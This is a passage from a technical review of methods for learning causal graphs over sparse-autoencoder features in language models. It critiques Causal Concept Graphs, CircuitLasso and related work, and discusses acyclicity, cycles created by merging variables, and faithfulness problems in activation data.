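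They then trained an SAE with 256 features on these vectors, separately for each data set. The SAE keeps the 13 largest activations for each question and sets the rest to zero. The graph covers the 64 features that are active most often, so it has 4,032 possible arrows. The 300 questions, with 13 active features each, give 3,900 non-zero activations. On average, each of the 64 features is therefore active in at most 61 questions, which is very little data for choosing among that many arrows.

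Let C be the table of activations, with a row for each question and a column for each feature, and let Wᵢⱼ be the weight of the arrow from feature i to feature j. The algorithm looks for the W that minimises

‖C − CW‖² + λ₁ Σ |Wᵢⱼ| + λ₂ h(W)

The first term is the error in predicting each feature as a weighted sum of its parents, and the second favours graphs with few arrows. The third penalises cycles:

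h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − 64

Here W∘W is the matrix of squared weights. The trace adds up all the paths that lead back to their start, so h is zero only when there are none. The three fitted graphs have between 226 and 260 arrows, about four per feature, and values of h around 0.0005. Meherab and colleagues treat this as zero, but h would also be about 0.0005 if two features pointed at each other with weights of 0.15 each. Their evaluation would count both of these as arrows, since it counts any weight above 0.01.

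A more serious problem is that none of these arrows can represent a causal effect inside the network. The encoder computes all the features from the same vector, and no feature at layer 12 is an input to another, at the same token or at a different one. Setting one feature's activation to zero leaves the other 63 unchanged and affects only later layers. The correct causal graph over these 64 variables therefore has no arrows. The dependencies behind the fitted arrows must have other sources, such as the wording of the questions, earlier computations that feed several features, and the limit of 13 active features, which lets one feature displace another. Meherab and colleagues list the use of a single layer as a limitation, but only because reasoning probably spans several layers.

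### What the fidelity score measures

In the main result, features chosen using the causal graph had a Causal Fidelity Score of 5.65, averaged over the three data sets. Three other ways of choosing features scored 3.38, 2.48 and 1.03. Meherab and colleagues interpret this as evidence that their graph identifies features with large causal effects.

To compute the score, they set column i of C to zero, recalculate CW, and average the change over the features to which i has an arrow. They describe this as an intervention, but CW is the output of the fitted linear model, and they never rerun GPT-2 with the feature changed. The answer follows from the algebra. The model's prediction for feature j on question n is the sum of Cₙₖ Wₖⱼ over all features k, so setting Cₙᵢ to zero changes it by exactly Cₙᵢ Wᵢⱼ. Adding up the questions gives

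Δᵢ = (total activation of feature i) × (average weight of its outgoing arrows)

Both factors are known before the supposed intervention. An arrow that exists only because two topics occur in the same questions contributes as much to Δ as an arrow that reflects a real cause.

The score compares the 20 features with the most outgoing arrows with 20 random features. For each pair it takes the ratio of the two values of Δ, raising any denominator below 0.001 to 0.001 and capping the ratio at 10. A random feature without outgoing arrows has a Δ of zero, so its pair will usually score 10. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that many random features have no outgoing arrows, and argue that the cap makes 5.65 a conservative lower bound.

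A score close to the published one can arise even when no feature with outgoing arrows has a larger effect than any other. Suppose half of the random features have no outgoing arrows and the rest have the same Δ as the chosen features. Half of the ratios are then 10 and the other half are 1, which gives a score of 5.5.

The comparison with other methods has a similar flaw, because it favors ranking features by their number of arrows. A feature without arrows adds nothing to the numerator, and neither of the other rankings considers arrows. Ranking features by the variance of their activations scores 3.38, and ranking them by size scores 2.48. Meherab and colleagues name the variance ranking after ROME, an established method that corrupts a model's input and then restores internal states to see which ones recover the answer, but they say that their version omits this procedure.

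The random baseline is also strange. It is 1.032 with a standard deviation of 0.034 on all three data sets, although each has its own features and graph. If half of the features had no outgoing arrows, a quarter of random pairs would compare a feature that has them with one that doesn't, and those pairs alone would raise the baseline to about 2.5.

The most telling result is from LogiQA, which has the highest score of the three data sets, 5.77, even though its prompts were nearly empty because LogiQA stores its text in separate fields. Meherab and colleagues attribute the score to the problems' cleaner deductive structure, but a measure of how a model reasons should not be highest when the model has almost nothing to read. The differences between methods are statistically significant (p < 0.0001 over 15 runs), but this only shows that repeated fits to the same 300 questions give similar scores.

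*LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025), an earlier study by Song, Sun and colleagues, drew arrows within a layer on a much larger scale. The researchers trained a linear model on activations from one layer of Pythia-160M over 50 million tokens. In the linear model, each feature depends on other features at the same token and on features up to 20 tokens earlier. The method recovered the true relations well in simulated data. In the real activations, it found an arrow with weight 0.81 from nationality adjectives to the nouns that follow them, and another from "appeals" to "affirmed" in legal texts.

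These arrows make sense as descriptions of English, but a feature at one token is not an input to the same layer at a later token. The text was also fixed in advance, so the feature could not influence later features through the model's output. Song and colleagues judged the arrows learned from real activations by reading what the features respond to, and did not ablate any features. They also proved that individual features cannot be identified under their model without further assumptions about how the features are related.

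### Regression along the computation order

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, avoid arrows within a layer. Their method, CircuitLasso, allows an arrow only from a component to one that the network computes later. With the order fixed, the search for a graph splits into separate regressions. For each component j, the algorithm chooses weights aᵢⱼ that minimise

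‖xⱼ − Σ aᵢⱼ xᵢ‖² + λ Σ |aᵢⱼ|

where both sums run over the earlier components i, and each x lists one component's activations over all the prompts. This is the lasso, a standard form of linear regression in which the penalty on absolute size makes many weights exactly zero. The remaining weights are the arrows. The method needs one forward pass per prompt to collect the activations, and no interventions.

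Fixing the order also prevents the variables' scales from affecting the direction of the edges. Yin and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald that algorithms which learn the order by minimising squared error can succeed on simulated data just by sorting variables by variance. For example, suppose X has variance 1 and Y = X + ε, where ε also has variance 1. The graph X → Y leaves a total variance of 1 + 1 = 2 unexplained, and Y → X leaves 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the algorithm correctly picks X → Y. If we record Y in units twice as large, its values halve. X → Y then leaves 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and Y → X leaves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the algorithm picks the wrong direction. Causal Concept Graphs can have this problem because they learn the order from the data in the same way, and the scale of an SAE feature depends on how the SAE was trained and normalised.

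Yin and colleagues call their linear model a "surrogate" for the network's nonlinear computation, intended to identify which components influence which others, without measuring the exact causal effects. They accept that the data omit some common causes, and they interpret the residual as the error of a linear approximation, since a network's activations contain no random noise. But a non-zero lasso weight shows only that one component helps to predict another once the algorithm has used the rest. A separate test is needed to determine whether the first component also influences the second.

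### A test on known circuits

InterpBench, a collection of 86 transformers with known circuits, makes it possible to compare a learned graph with the true circuit. Yin and colleagues used its 16 main synthetic cases and one language task, indirect object identification, in which a model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name ("Mary").

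They compared CircuitLasso with edge attribution patching (EAP), a fast approximation to activation patching. Patching every edge separately would require a forward pass for each one. EAP instead runs the network on an original prompt and a corrupted one, and then makes one backward pass, which gives the gradient of the output measure R with respect to every component's input. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), the score of the edge from u to v is

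(change in u's activation between the two prompts) · (gradient of R with respect to v's input)

This linear estimate can be badly off where the network's response is nonlinear. For example, if v has saturated on the original prompt, its gradient is near zero even though a large change in u would matter. A variant called EAP-ig ("integrated gradients") reduces the error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

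Structural Hamming distance (SHD) measures accuracy by counting the edges that one would have to add, delete or reverse to turn the learned graph into the true one. If the true graph is A → B → C and a method returns A → B and A → C, it has missed B → C and wrongly added A → C, so the SHD is 2. When the order of the nodes is known, no learned edge can point backwards, so SHD is the number of missed edges plus the number of false ones.

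The table gives averages per case. The last row gives the score of a graph with no edges, calculated from the number of true edges in each synthetic case.

| Method | SHD, all 17 cases | SHD, 16 synthetic cases | Missed edges (synthetic) | False edges (synthetic) | Runtime in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 2.34 | 1.90 | 0.44 | 16.3 |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 2.19 | 1.65 | 0.54 | 49.1 |
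| EAP | 3.61 | 3.08 | 2.23 | 0.85 | 33.7 |
| Empty graph | – | 3.31 | 3.31 | 0 | – |

Yin and colleagues describe the result as "efficiency at parity of accuracy", and the table supports that description. CircuitLasso was three times as fast as EAP-ig and nearly as accurate. A version with nonlinear regressions reached an SHD of 2.84 but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one.

Accuracy is low, though. On average, CircuitLasso found only 40% of the true edges in a case, compared with 49% for EAP-ig and 30% for EAP. Missed edges make up 81% of CircuitLasso's errors, and it beats an empty graph by about one edge per case. In one case with eight true edges, CircuitLasso and EAP-ig each missed six and added five false ones, so an empty graph would have been more accurate. The averages also imply that on indirect object identification, the only task with natural sentences, CircuitLasso and EAP-ig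 had distances of about 16 and EAP about 12.

The test is limited evidence about SAE features for two reasons. Its variables were the outputs of whole attention and feed-forward components, so it does not cover dictionaries with tens of thousands of entries. The regression also used both the original prompts and corrupted versions that an experimenter had designed to differ in whatever mattered for the task, and a sample of ordinary text would not contain this helpful contrast.

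### The hunger arrow

Yin and colleagues then applied CircuitLasso to SAE features of GPT-2 small, for which no true graph is available. Each of the 12 layers has 32,768 features, so the regression from one layer to the next has about a billion weights. They used 8,551 sentences from CoLA, a collection of sentences that linguists have marked as acceptable or unacceptable, and averaged each feature's activation over the tokens of each sentence.

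Some of the arrows are plausible. For example, a chain of similar features leads from layer 8 to a feature in layer 12 for words ending in "-self". A simple check supported the layer 12 feature's label. In "He said that himself was hungry", its activation is 1.35 at "himself", and replacing that word with "him" reduces the activation to zero.

The same feature also has an arrow from a layer-11 feature for hunger and thirst. Yin and colleagues call this arrow spurious and suggest that the two kinds of word often occur together in the data. The sentence about the hungry man is an example, but the arrow cannot be right there. Attention in GPT-2 brings in information only from earlier positions, so nothing the network computes at "hungry" can affect what it computes at "himself", two words before. Averaging over tokens removed their positions from the data, and the regression produced a false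 arrow even though the computation order between layers was correct.

Yin and colleagues also say that some paths look "anti-causal", because a feature for eating in layer 8 has an arrow to one for hunger in layer 9, whereas people get hungry before they eat. This objection is weaker, because a network need not represent events in the order they happen and may well infer from a mention of eating that somebody was hungry.

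A different problem is that the arrows into the output end at the linguists' judgment of each sentence, which a linear classifier predicts from the last layer's features, and not at anything GPT-2 produces. The classifier got 95.7% of the training sentences right but only 72.8% of the test sentences. With a penalty so strong that almost all the weights vanished, it still got 69.1% of the test sentences right. Most of what the large weights add is therefore specific to the training set, and Yin and colleagues use these weights to choose the starting points of their circuits.

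Yin and colleagues tested whole circuits inside GPT-2 by ablating SAE features. The circuits from CircuitLasso had about the same circuit fidelity as those from SHIFT, which selects features by their measured effects. *CircuitKIT* (2026) warns that a different type of ablation can reverse such comparisons. But to test single arrows, Yin and colleagues set the weight to zero in the linear surrogate, as Meherab and colleagues did. They could have tested the arrow from hunger to "-self" directly by ablating the hunger feature in layer 11 and measuring the "-self" feature in layer 12.

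The last experiment was a practical success, but it did not rely on the causal graph. The task was to predict people's professions from short biographies without relying on gender. Yin and colleagues ranked the features of a single layer by their weight in a linear classifier, identified the gender-related ones by hand, removed them and retrained the classifier. On Gemma-2-9B, this method reached 96.9% accuracy in about two minutes, while SHIFT reached 96.0% in nearly 18. They say that the experiment did not test multilayer circuits.

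### Arrows measured in the network

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, ran the missing kind of experiment, but on networks trained on the gene activity of individual cells. In the main run, he ablated 120 SAE features in the model Geneformer, one at a time, while it processed 200 cells, and recorded how every feature in the later layers changed.

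Ablating a feature in the first layer changed about 2,500 later features on average, and ablating one in layer 15 changed about 600, although only two layers remained. The paper's totals are inconsistent (52,116 effects in one place and about 165,000 in another), but both amount to hundreds per feature. The graphs of Meherab and colleagues have about four arrows per feature. These sparse graphs could still be correct, because an ablation measures the total effect along all paths, and a few direct arrows per feature can produce many indirect effects. But a feature's number of arrows doesn't show how many other features it affects.

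Kendiukhov also compared the ablations with co-activation, which is the kind of evidence a regression uses. At the three pairs of layers he compared, 90.6%, 94.8% and 91.7% of the features that responded to an ablation were also on a list of features that tend to be active together with features of the earlier layer. He concludes that the two methods validate each other. But the lists contained 89%, 95% and 91% of all 4,608 features in the later layer, so random lists of the same length would give almost exactly the same overlaps. In this comparison, co-activation gave essentially no information about which features would respond.

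Arrows that come from the network's own computation can still be unhelpful. In a post on the forum LessWrong, David Udell describes trying to explain GPT-2 small's next-word predictions with an existing method that uses gradients to estimate how SAE features affect one another and the output. For two of the five prompts he tried, the feature with the largest contribution matched the model's top prediction, such as the closing bracket after "Copyright (C". But for both prompts, the strongest arrows from earlier features explained little, because they came from two features with no clear meaning and one for casual exclamations.

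Five prompts and one team's interpretation of the features are thin evidence, and gradients only approximate the effect of an intervention. Still, this failure differs from the one with the hunger arrow. The arrows here may have been roughly correct, but the features they connected were not interpretable enough to explain the prediction, so better inference about the arrows would not fix the problem.

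### Frequencies in place of probabilities

Several recent methods give each edge a number that looks like a posterior probability. *CIRCUS* (2026) starts from one graph of attribution scores, prunes it under many different settings, and records how often each edge survives. It compares these frequencies to the inclusion probabilities of Bayesian statistics. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeatedly deletes random examples from the data set, reruns the circuit search, and leaves a component undecided if the runs disagree. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) resamples the examples and looks for edges with consistent scores. This method improved circuit fidelity on several tasks.

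These frequencies are useful for discarding edges that depend on an arbitrary threshold or a handful of prompts. But they measure how stable an algorithm's output is, whereas a posterior measures how probable an edge is under stated assumptions. In the earlier example of two linear Gaussian variables, X → Y has a posterior probability of one half, but an algorithm that always breaks ties the same way could return it from every resample. Stability also doesn't reveal a common cause. If Yin and colleagues had resampled their sentences, the arrow from hunger to "-self" would probably have remained in most resamples, because hungry people and reflexive pronouns would still have appeared in the same sentences.

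## Can the graph over features be acyclic?

The Bayesian method samples only DAGs, so it cannot represent feedback. This is often a problem in biology, because two genes may regulate each other and a single measurement per cell does not show which acted first. In a neural network, whether feedback exists depends on what the investigator counts as one variable.

### Layer, position and step

Suppose we label each variable with the layer at which the SAE reads it, its token position, and its generation step (the forward pass that computed it). Within a pass, a feature depends only on earlier layers, at its own position or earlier ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses this rule to draw graphs of how features combine to produce an output. It holds the attention patterns fixed, so its arrows leave out a feature's influence on where a head attends. *Tracing Attention Computation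 Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) adds that influence, which also comes from earlier layers, so the rule still holds.

Every arrow within a forward pass leads to a higher layer, so these arrows can't form a cycle. Between passes, the model samples a token and appends it to the prompt, which adds arrows from the output of one step to the input of the next. If we sort the variables by step, and by layer within each step, every arrow points forward, so the graph is acyclic whatever the network's weights are.

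In GPT-style models, the position label can usually replace the step label. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so appending a token leaves the activations at all earlier positions unchanged. The step label is still needed if an experimenter edits a feature in one forward pass but not in the next.

Features that an SAE computes from the same layer and position have no arrows between them, which was the problem with the single-layer graph of Causal Concept Graphs. Neither of two such features is an input to the other, but because SAE directions overlap, a careless experiment can appear to show feedback between them. Suppose someone adds 4 units of feature A's direction to the residual stream and runs the encoder again on the edited vector. If feature B's row of the encoder has an inner product of 0.1 with A's direction, B's input rises by 0.4. Adding B's direction may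 likewise raise A.

### How merging creates cycles

Few people want a graph with a node for "hunger at layer 9, position 4". They would rather have one node for hunger, and this is where cycles come from. Suppose concept A at layer 5 drives concept B at layer 8, while B at layer 6 drives A at layer 9:

A₅ → B₈ and B₆ → A₉

These are two separate arrows among four variables. Without the layer labels, they merge into A ⇄ B, which suggests that a signal travels from A to B and back. No signal does so here, because B₈ has no arrow to A₉. The chain A₅ → B₈ → A₉ would also merge into A ⇄ B, but there a signal does return to concept A.

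Merging features in this way would create cycles in the circuit that Yin and colleagues learned for GPT-2 small. The circuit has an arrow from an eating feature in layer 8 to a hunger feature in layer 9, and another from that hunger feature to a second eating feature in layer 10. Merging the two eating features gives eating ⇄ hunger. The circuit's chain of "-self" features from layer 8 to layer 12 would collapse into one node with an arrow to itself. These arrows are untested regression weights, but correct arrows would merge in the same way.

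Merging generation steps can also create cycles. Suppose a feature for doubt makes a model write "wait", and reading that word reactivates the feature. If we label the feature by step, this is a chain through the written word. If we average the feature over the whole answer, the chain becomes an arrow from doubt to itself.

A recurrent network applies the same units once per token, and a looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times. A diagram of the units may therefore contain real cycles, but labelling each unit with its pass number turns the diagram back into a DAG. Merging is also easier to justify here because the same weights act in every pass, so the arrow from A in pass 1 to B in pass 2 follows the same equation as the arrow from A in pass 2 to B in pass 3. An ordinary transformer has different weights in each layer and usually a separate SAE for each, so even whether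 A₅ and A₉ represent the same concept is a matter of judgment.

Merging token positions within a single forward pass cannot create a cycle if the layers stay separate. It can still distort the graph because an edge may favour the correct answer at one position and work against it at another, so its scores cancel when added. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured this effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task. They ranked the edges once by the sum of their absolute scores and once by a sum that let opposite signs cancel within a prompt. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% when they applied the same ranking to different parts of the data.

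Adding up scores also favours edges with small effects at many positions over edges with a large effect at just one. The corresponding comparison gave a 17.5% difference, against 3.6% for the control.

### What a known order buys

If we know the order of the variables, each pair either has an arrow from the earlier variable to the later one or has no arrow. With n variables there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so there are 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible graphs. The counts for when the order is unknown come from *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

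| Variables | All DAGs | DAGs that fit a known order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29,281 | 1,024 |
| 10 | about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 3.5 × 10¹³ |

For ten features, the order rules out all but about one in 119,000 acyclic graphs. Layers rule out even more, because features in the same layer cannot be connected. If five of the ten features are in one layer and five in a later one, only 25 arrows are possible, which leaves about 34 million graphs.

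The saving in computation is greater than these counts suggest. As in order MCMC, a fixed order lets us choose each variable's parents separately. If the prior also treats the variables separately, the posterior splits into one search per variable:

P(G | data, order) = P(Pa₁ | data) × … × P(Paₙ | data)

P(Paᵢ = U | data) = S(Xᵢ, U) / Σ S(Xᵢ, V)

The sum runs over every set V of variables that come before Xᵢ. In *Efficient Sampling and Structure Learning of Bayesian Networks*, Kuipers, Suter and Moffa (2018) count 2ⁿ − 1 local scores for all the variables together. Ten variables need 1,023 scores to cover all 3.5 × 10¹³ graphs consistent with the ordering. As Kuipers and Moffa explain, one can then draw each variable's parents independently. Each graph drawn this way is an independent sample from the exact posterior over those graphs.

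Whole dictionaries are still unmanageable. A feature with 16,000 candidate parents in the previous layer has about 128 million possible parent sets, even if we allow it at most two parents. But the searches for different features can run in parallel, and an investigator interested in one feature can search for only that feature's parents. She can also shorten the list of candidates first. With 20 candidates, a feature has about a million possible parent sets, even with no limit on the number of parents. Kuipers and colleagues let each variable have one extra parent from outside its list, which helps to correct a bad first selection.

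A known order also removes the uncertainty about direction. Markov equivalent graphs connect the same pairs of variables and differ only in the direction of some arrows. The order fixes every direction, so no two graphs that fit it are equivalent. In the earlier example of two linear Gaussian variables, not knowing the direction gave a misleading mean effect of 0.4. If X is in an earlier layer than Y, only X → Y and the empty graph are possible. The data strongly favour X → Y, so the mean effect is about 0.8.

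A Gaussian process network also no longer has to infer the direction of each arrow from its assumptions about the noise. Which arrows exist is still uncertain, and can be hard to determine because activations are deterministic functions of the prompt and several sets of parents may predict a feature equally well.

### The price of the labels

The GPT-2 small SAEs that Yin and colleagues used give 39 million labelled variables on a 100-token prompt (12 layers × 32,768 features × 100 positions). A concept with a feature in every layer has 1,200 copies on this prompt and would have 12,000 on a 1,000-token prompt.

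Most of these copies are zero on any given prompt. In the models that Ameisen and colleagues studied, about a hundred features are active at each position, so a prompt of 20 tokens has about 2,000 active features, and the order permits an arrow between roughly a million pairs of them. Ameisen and colleagues prune their graphs, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and lowers the explained behaviour by 20%. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

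Methods that calculate edges from weights and activations can draw a graph for a single prompt. A statistical method cannot, because one prompt gives one row of data, and running it again gives the same row. It needs many prompts, and each column has to mean the same thing in all of them. Columns tied to word positions don't meet this requirement. The second word is "war" in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" but "Black" in a similar sentence about the Black Plague, where "lasted" and every word after it come one position later. Longer prompts also have columns that shorter ones lack.

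Haklay and colleagues deal with this by dividing prompts into labelled spans, using what they call a schema. "War" and "Black Plague" both become the subject span, which counts as a single position however many tokens it has. For each pair of spans, they add up the scores of the edges between them and average over the prompts. The spans come in the same order in every prompt and the layers stay separate, so merging tokens this way creates no cycles within a pass. In tests with two language models and three tasks, the resulting circuits had better circuit fidelity for their size than circuits that ignore position. A language model can also write and apply the schema, with comparable results.

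A schema works only for prompts that share a structure, so a posterior built on it describes the network's behaviour on one type of sentence. Even then, the graph may differ from prompt to prompt. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, treat a transformer as a DAG of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, which has 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small even without positions. They searched for 1,000-edge circuits for indirect object identification. A single circuit for the whole data set recovered about 65% of the model's performance, while circuits found from individual prompts recovered less than 50% on average.

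In one case, the circuit found from a prompt failed on that prompt, but circuits found from its paraphrases succeeded. Wu and Barez attribute this to noisy gradients and a scoring method that ignores how edges combine. Some of the variation between prompts may therefore be measurement error rather than a difference in what the network computes.

Reading features at only a few layers, such as 4, 8 and 12, takes less computation and still gives an acyclic graph. An effect that passes through a skipped layer appears as a direct arrow. But a feature in a skipped layer can be a hidden common cause of two measured features.

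### Models that allow cycles

One could instead keep the merged variables and use a model that permits feedback. BayCausal, which Jin, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Causal Discovery with Cycles and Latent Confounders*, developed for observational data in general, is a Bayesian method of this kind. Leaving out the intercept and measured background variables such as age, its model is

Y = BY + LC + E

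Y is the list of variables, and the entry of B in row i and column j is the direct effect of variable j on variable i. C contains hidden common causes, L contains their effects on the variables, and E contains an independent error for each variable. Because Y appears on both sides, the equation describes an equilibrium, a state that stays the same when we apply the right-hand side to it.

Suppose that Y₁ = 0.5Y₂ + 1 and Y₂ = 0.4Y₁. If both start at 0 and we update them together, Y₁ takes the values 1, 1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.24 and approaches 1.25, while Y₂ approaches 0.5. The updates converge from any starting point if all eigenvalues of B are smaller than 1 in absolute value, which BayCausal assumes.

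The assumption also helps identify the effects. We can rewrite the same two equations as Y₂ = 2Y₁ − 2 and Y₁ = 2.5Y₂, which have the same solution but imply much stronger effects. Repeatedly updating the variables with these equations moves them further from the solution unless they start there, so BayCausal rules this version out. Jin and colleagues prove that the arrows among the measured variables are identifiable if the errors are non-Gaussian, the hidden causes are Gaussian and no two cycles share a variable. An MCMC algorithm samples the effects and the number of hidden causes.

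Jin and colleagues tested BayCausal on simulated data with seven variables, two separate cycles and two hidden causes. It recovered all the arrows among the seven variables, with no false ones, in 43 of 50 data sets of 1,000 samples and in all 50 data sets of 5,000. Three older methods never recovered the full set of arrows without false ones, but the simulated data came from the model that BayCausal assumes. On real data about women living with HIV, BayCausal found a loop between physical symptoms of depression and negative mood. Jin and colleagues cite earlier studies that fit this result, but they had no experiment to test it.

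Merged features would break several of these assumptions. If concept B forms one cycle with A and another with C, the two cycles share a variable, and the proof no longer applies. The model is also linear, and Jin and colleagues warn that it may need too much computation with many variables.

The more basic difficulty is that an ordinary transformer runs each layer once and then stops, so it has no equilibrium for the equation to describe. A cyclic model can fit its activations perfectly and still be wrong about every effect. Let a be the activation of A at layer 5 and b the activation of B at layer 6. Suppose that they are independent across prompts and non-Gaussian, and that the later layers compute

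A₉ = a + 0.5b

B₈ = b + 0.4a

An investigator who records each concept only at its last layer has two columns of data, A₉ and B₈. Simple algebra shows that these columns also satisfy

A₉ = 0.5B₈ + 0.8a

B₈ = 0.4A₉ + 0.8b

This looks exactly like a feedback loop that settles, with independent non-Gaussian errors 0.8a and 0.8b. A method that assumes such a loop would report effects of 0.5 and 0.4, and more data would only strengthen that result. But both effects are zero. Setting A₉ by hand cannot change B₈, which the network computes one layer earlier, and setting B₈ does not change A₉, which depends only on a and b. The columns are related because a and b are causes of both, but BayCausal allows only Gaussian hidden causes.

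An equilibrium model would make more sense for a network that repeats one block of layers until its activations stop changing, which an investigator can check by comparing successive passes. If the network stops before then, the equilibrium model overstates the feedback. In the numerical example, Y₁ and Y₂ are 1 and 0.4 after two updates, but 1.25 and 0.5 at equilibrium. The investigator can also record the activations at every pass, label them by pass, and use an acyclic graph.

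## Do dependencies between activations reveal causal edges?

Because the layers fix the direction of every possible arrow, an investigator only has to find out which arrows exist. She draws an arrow if a later feature still depends statistically on an earlier one after she accounts for the other measured features. This works only under two assumptions, both of which activations can violate: real arrows produce dependencies (faithfulness), and the data include every common cause of two measured features (causal sufficiency).

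### How a search deletes a true arrow

Li, Dai and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* that a chain X → Y → Z always violates faithfulness if Y is an exact function of X. Prompts with the same X all have the same Y, so Y and Z are independent given X, even though Y directly causes Z.

The PC algorithm, a standard method based on independence tests, gets this chain wrong. As *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning* (2012) describes, it removes the line between two variables if they are independent given some set of their neighbours, trying small sets before large ones. It starts with a line between every pair:

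1. With nothing held fixed, all three pairs are dependent, so all three lines stay.
2. Given Y, X and Z are independent, because X affects Z only through Y. The algorithm correctly removes the line between X and Z.
3. Given X, Y and Z are independent, because X determines Y. The algorithm removes the line between Y and Z, which is a true edge.
4. X and Y are dependent whatever we hold fixed, so their line stays.

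*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (Günther, Ninad and Runge, 2023) works through the same example and also finds that Z loses both its lines. The resulting graph implies that Z is unrelated to X and Y, which contradicts step 1. A larger sample would not help, because every test result was correct and the error came from assuming that independence means there is no arrow.

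A feature in layer 9 of a network is an exact function of the full contents of layer 8 at the same and earlier positions, but usually not of the few features that an investigator has picked. Those few are more likely to approximate the feature closely than to determine it exactly. The residual stream carries information forward by addition, so a feature may have near copies in later layers, as the chain of "-self" features in GPT-2 small suggests.

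Suppose that X has variance 1, that Y equals X plus an independent part with variance 0.01, and that Z equals Y plus another independent part with variance 1. The correlation between Y and Z given X is then about 0.10, and a test at the 5% level needs around 800 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting it. If the independent part of Y has variance 0.0001, the correlation is 0.01 and the test needs nearly 80,000 prompts. Running a language model on that many prompts is feasible, but the conclusion then depends on a ten-thousandth of the variance in Y.

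Cancelling paths are another problem besides exact functions, as Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020) note in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*. They also describe a variable that is usually 1 when exactly one of two fair coins shows heads, and 0 otherwise. It is independent of each coin alone but depends on the two together. A sampler that chose candidate parents by testing variables two at a time would discard both causes.

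### Several parent sets, one prediction

The Bayesian method compares scores instead of testing for independence, so it handles the chain X → Y → Z better than methods that rely on such tests. Z must have a parent, but if Y is an exact linear function of X, {X} and {Y} predict Z equally well, so the posterior is split between these two parent sets. The split correctly reflects that the data cannot distinguish them, and more prompts will not change this. The known order does not help, because X → Y → Z and Y ← X → Z both fit the order X, Y, Z.

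The same tie can arise when no variable is an exact function of another. *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (Peters, 2014) gives an example, presented here with different letters. A lies between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2, and B equals A plus noise of at most 0.3 in either direction. C is about 10 when B is above 0.5 and about 0 when B is below −0.5. A and B therefore always have the same sign, and only the sign matters for C, so once we know either A or B, the other does not improve the prediction of C.

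The graphs A → B → C and C ← A → B fit these data equally well, and both are consistent with the order A, B, C. In both graphs, moving A from −1.5 to 1.5 raises C by about 10. But the same change in B raises C by 10 in the first graph and has no effect on C in the second. If each graph has probability one half, the mean effect of B on C is 5, which is misleading because it is not the effect in either graph.

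Such ties violate the intersection property, under which C is independent of A and B together if it is independent of A given B and of B given A. The property does not hold for all probability distributions (*On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence*, 2025). When it does hold, each variable has only one Markov blanket, the smallest set of variables that makes all others useless for predicting it (*Learning Directed Acyclic Graphs from Partial Orderings*, 2024). Peters proves that, for continuous densities, the property can fail when the observed pairs of values fall into separate groups that share no value of A and no value of B. In his example, one group has negative values and the other positive.

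SAE features may often form such groups, because they are zero on most prompts. Suppose two features are active on exactly the same prompts, and a later feature responds only to whether a particular one of them is active. Then we can't tell from the data which one it responds to. Prompts that activate one without the other would let us tell.

Peters also shows that the graph is identifiable if every variable has additive noise whose range has no gaps. Gaussian noise meets this condition, so a Gaussian process network should in theory have a unique graph. But the data must actually contain the noise that the model assumes. In Peters's example, a Gaussian process can predict C about as well from A as from B, so any difference between the two scores comes mostly from the prior over curves.

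When there are more features than prompts, a linear regression without a penalty has infinitely many solutions that give the same predictions. Yin and colleagues, for example, had 32,768 features per layer and 8,551 sentences. The lasso penalty favors solutions with small weights, but these may not be the weights the network uses. If two features are exact copies on the same scale, any way of dividing the weight between them gives the same penalty.

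### What the noise term contains

Activations contain no random noise, so the noise term in a model of them has to stand for something else. Suppose that the network computes a later feature as B = g(A, U), where A is the measured features and U is everything else that goes into it. If we fit a curve f(A), the residual is

B − f(A) = [g(A, U) − m(A)] + [m(A) − f(A)]

where m(A) is the average of B over all prompts in the data with the same A. The first bracket comes from omitted features, and the second is misfit. Both depend on which prompts the investigator chose. The misfit is itself a function of A, and the effect of the omitted features may also be larger for some values of A than for others. Yin and colleagues therefore do not assume that their residuals are independent of the parents. The Gaussian process network does assume this, and its uncertainty estimates depend on it.

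The arrows can also change with the prompts, even when the network stays the same. Suppose that B = max(0, A − 1), so B responds to A only when A is above 1. On prompts where A is between 0 and 1, B is always zero and the learned graph has no arrow. On prompts where A is between 1 and 3, the graph has an arrow with slope 1 and no residual.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) divided prompts by task, answer and length to measure how much the grouping matters. When they pooled all the prompts of a task, differences between the groups accounted for most of the typical regression coefficient. The pooled regression thus mainly compared prompts with different answers or lengths, and was less informative about how the output varies with the feature among otherwise similar prompts.

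The number of prompts is a poor guide to the amount of evidence. The likelihood treats each prompt as an independent sample, even if it repeats an earlier one. If the data are three times as likely under one graph as under another, with the strengths of the arrows held fixed, entering every prompt ten times would make them 3¹⁰ = 59,049 times as likely, without adding any information. Prompts built from templates have a milder form of this problem. The 2,873 prompts that Vig and colleagues used came from only 17 sentence templates, so treating them as 2,873 independent samples would probably make the posterior too confident.

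### Common causes outside the data

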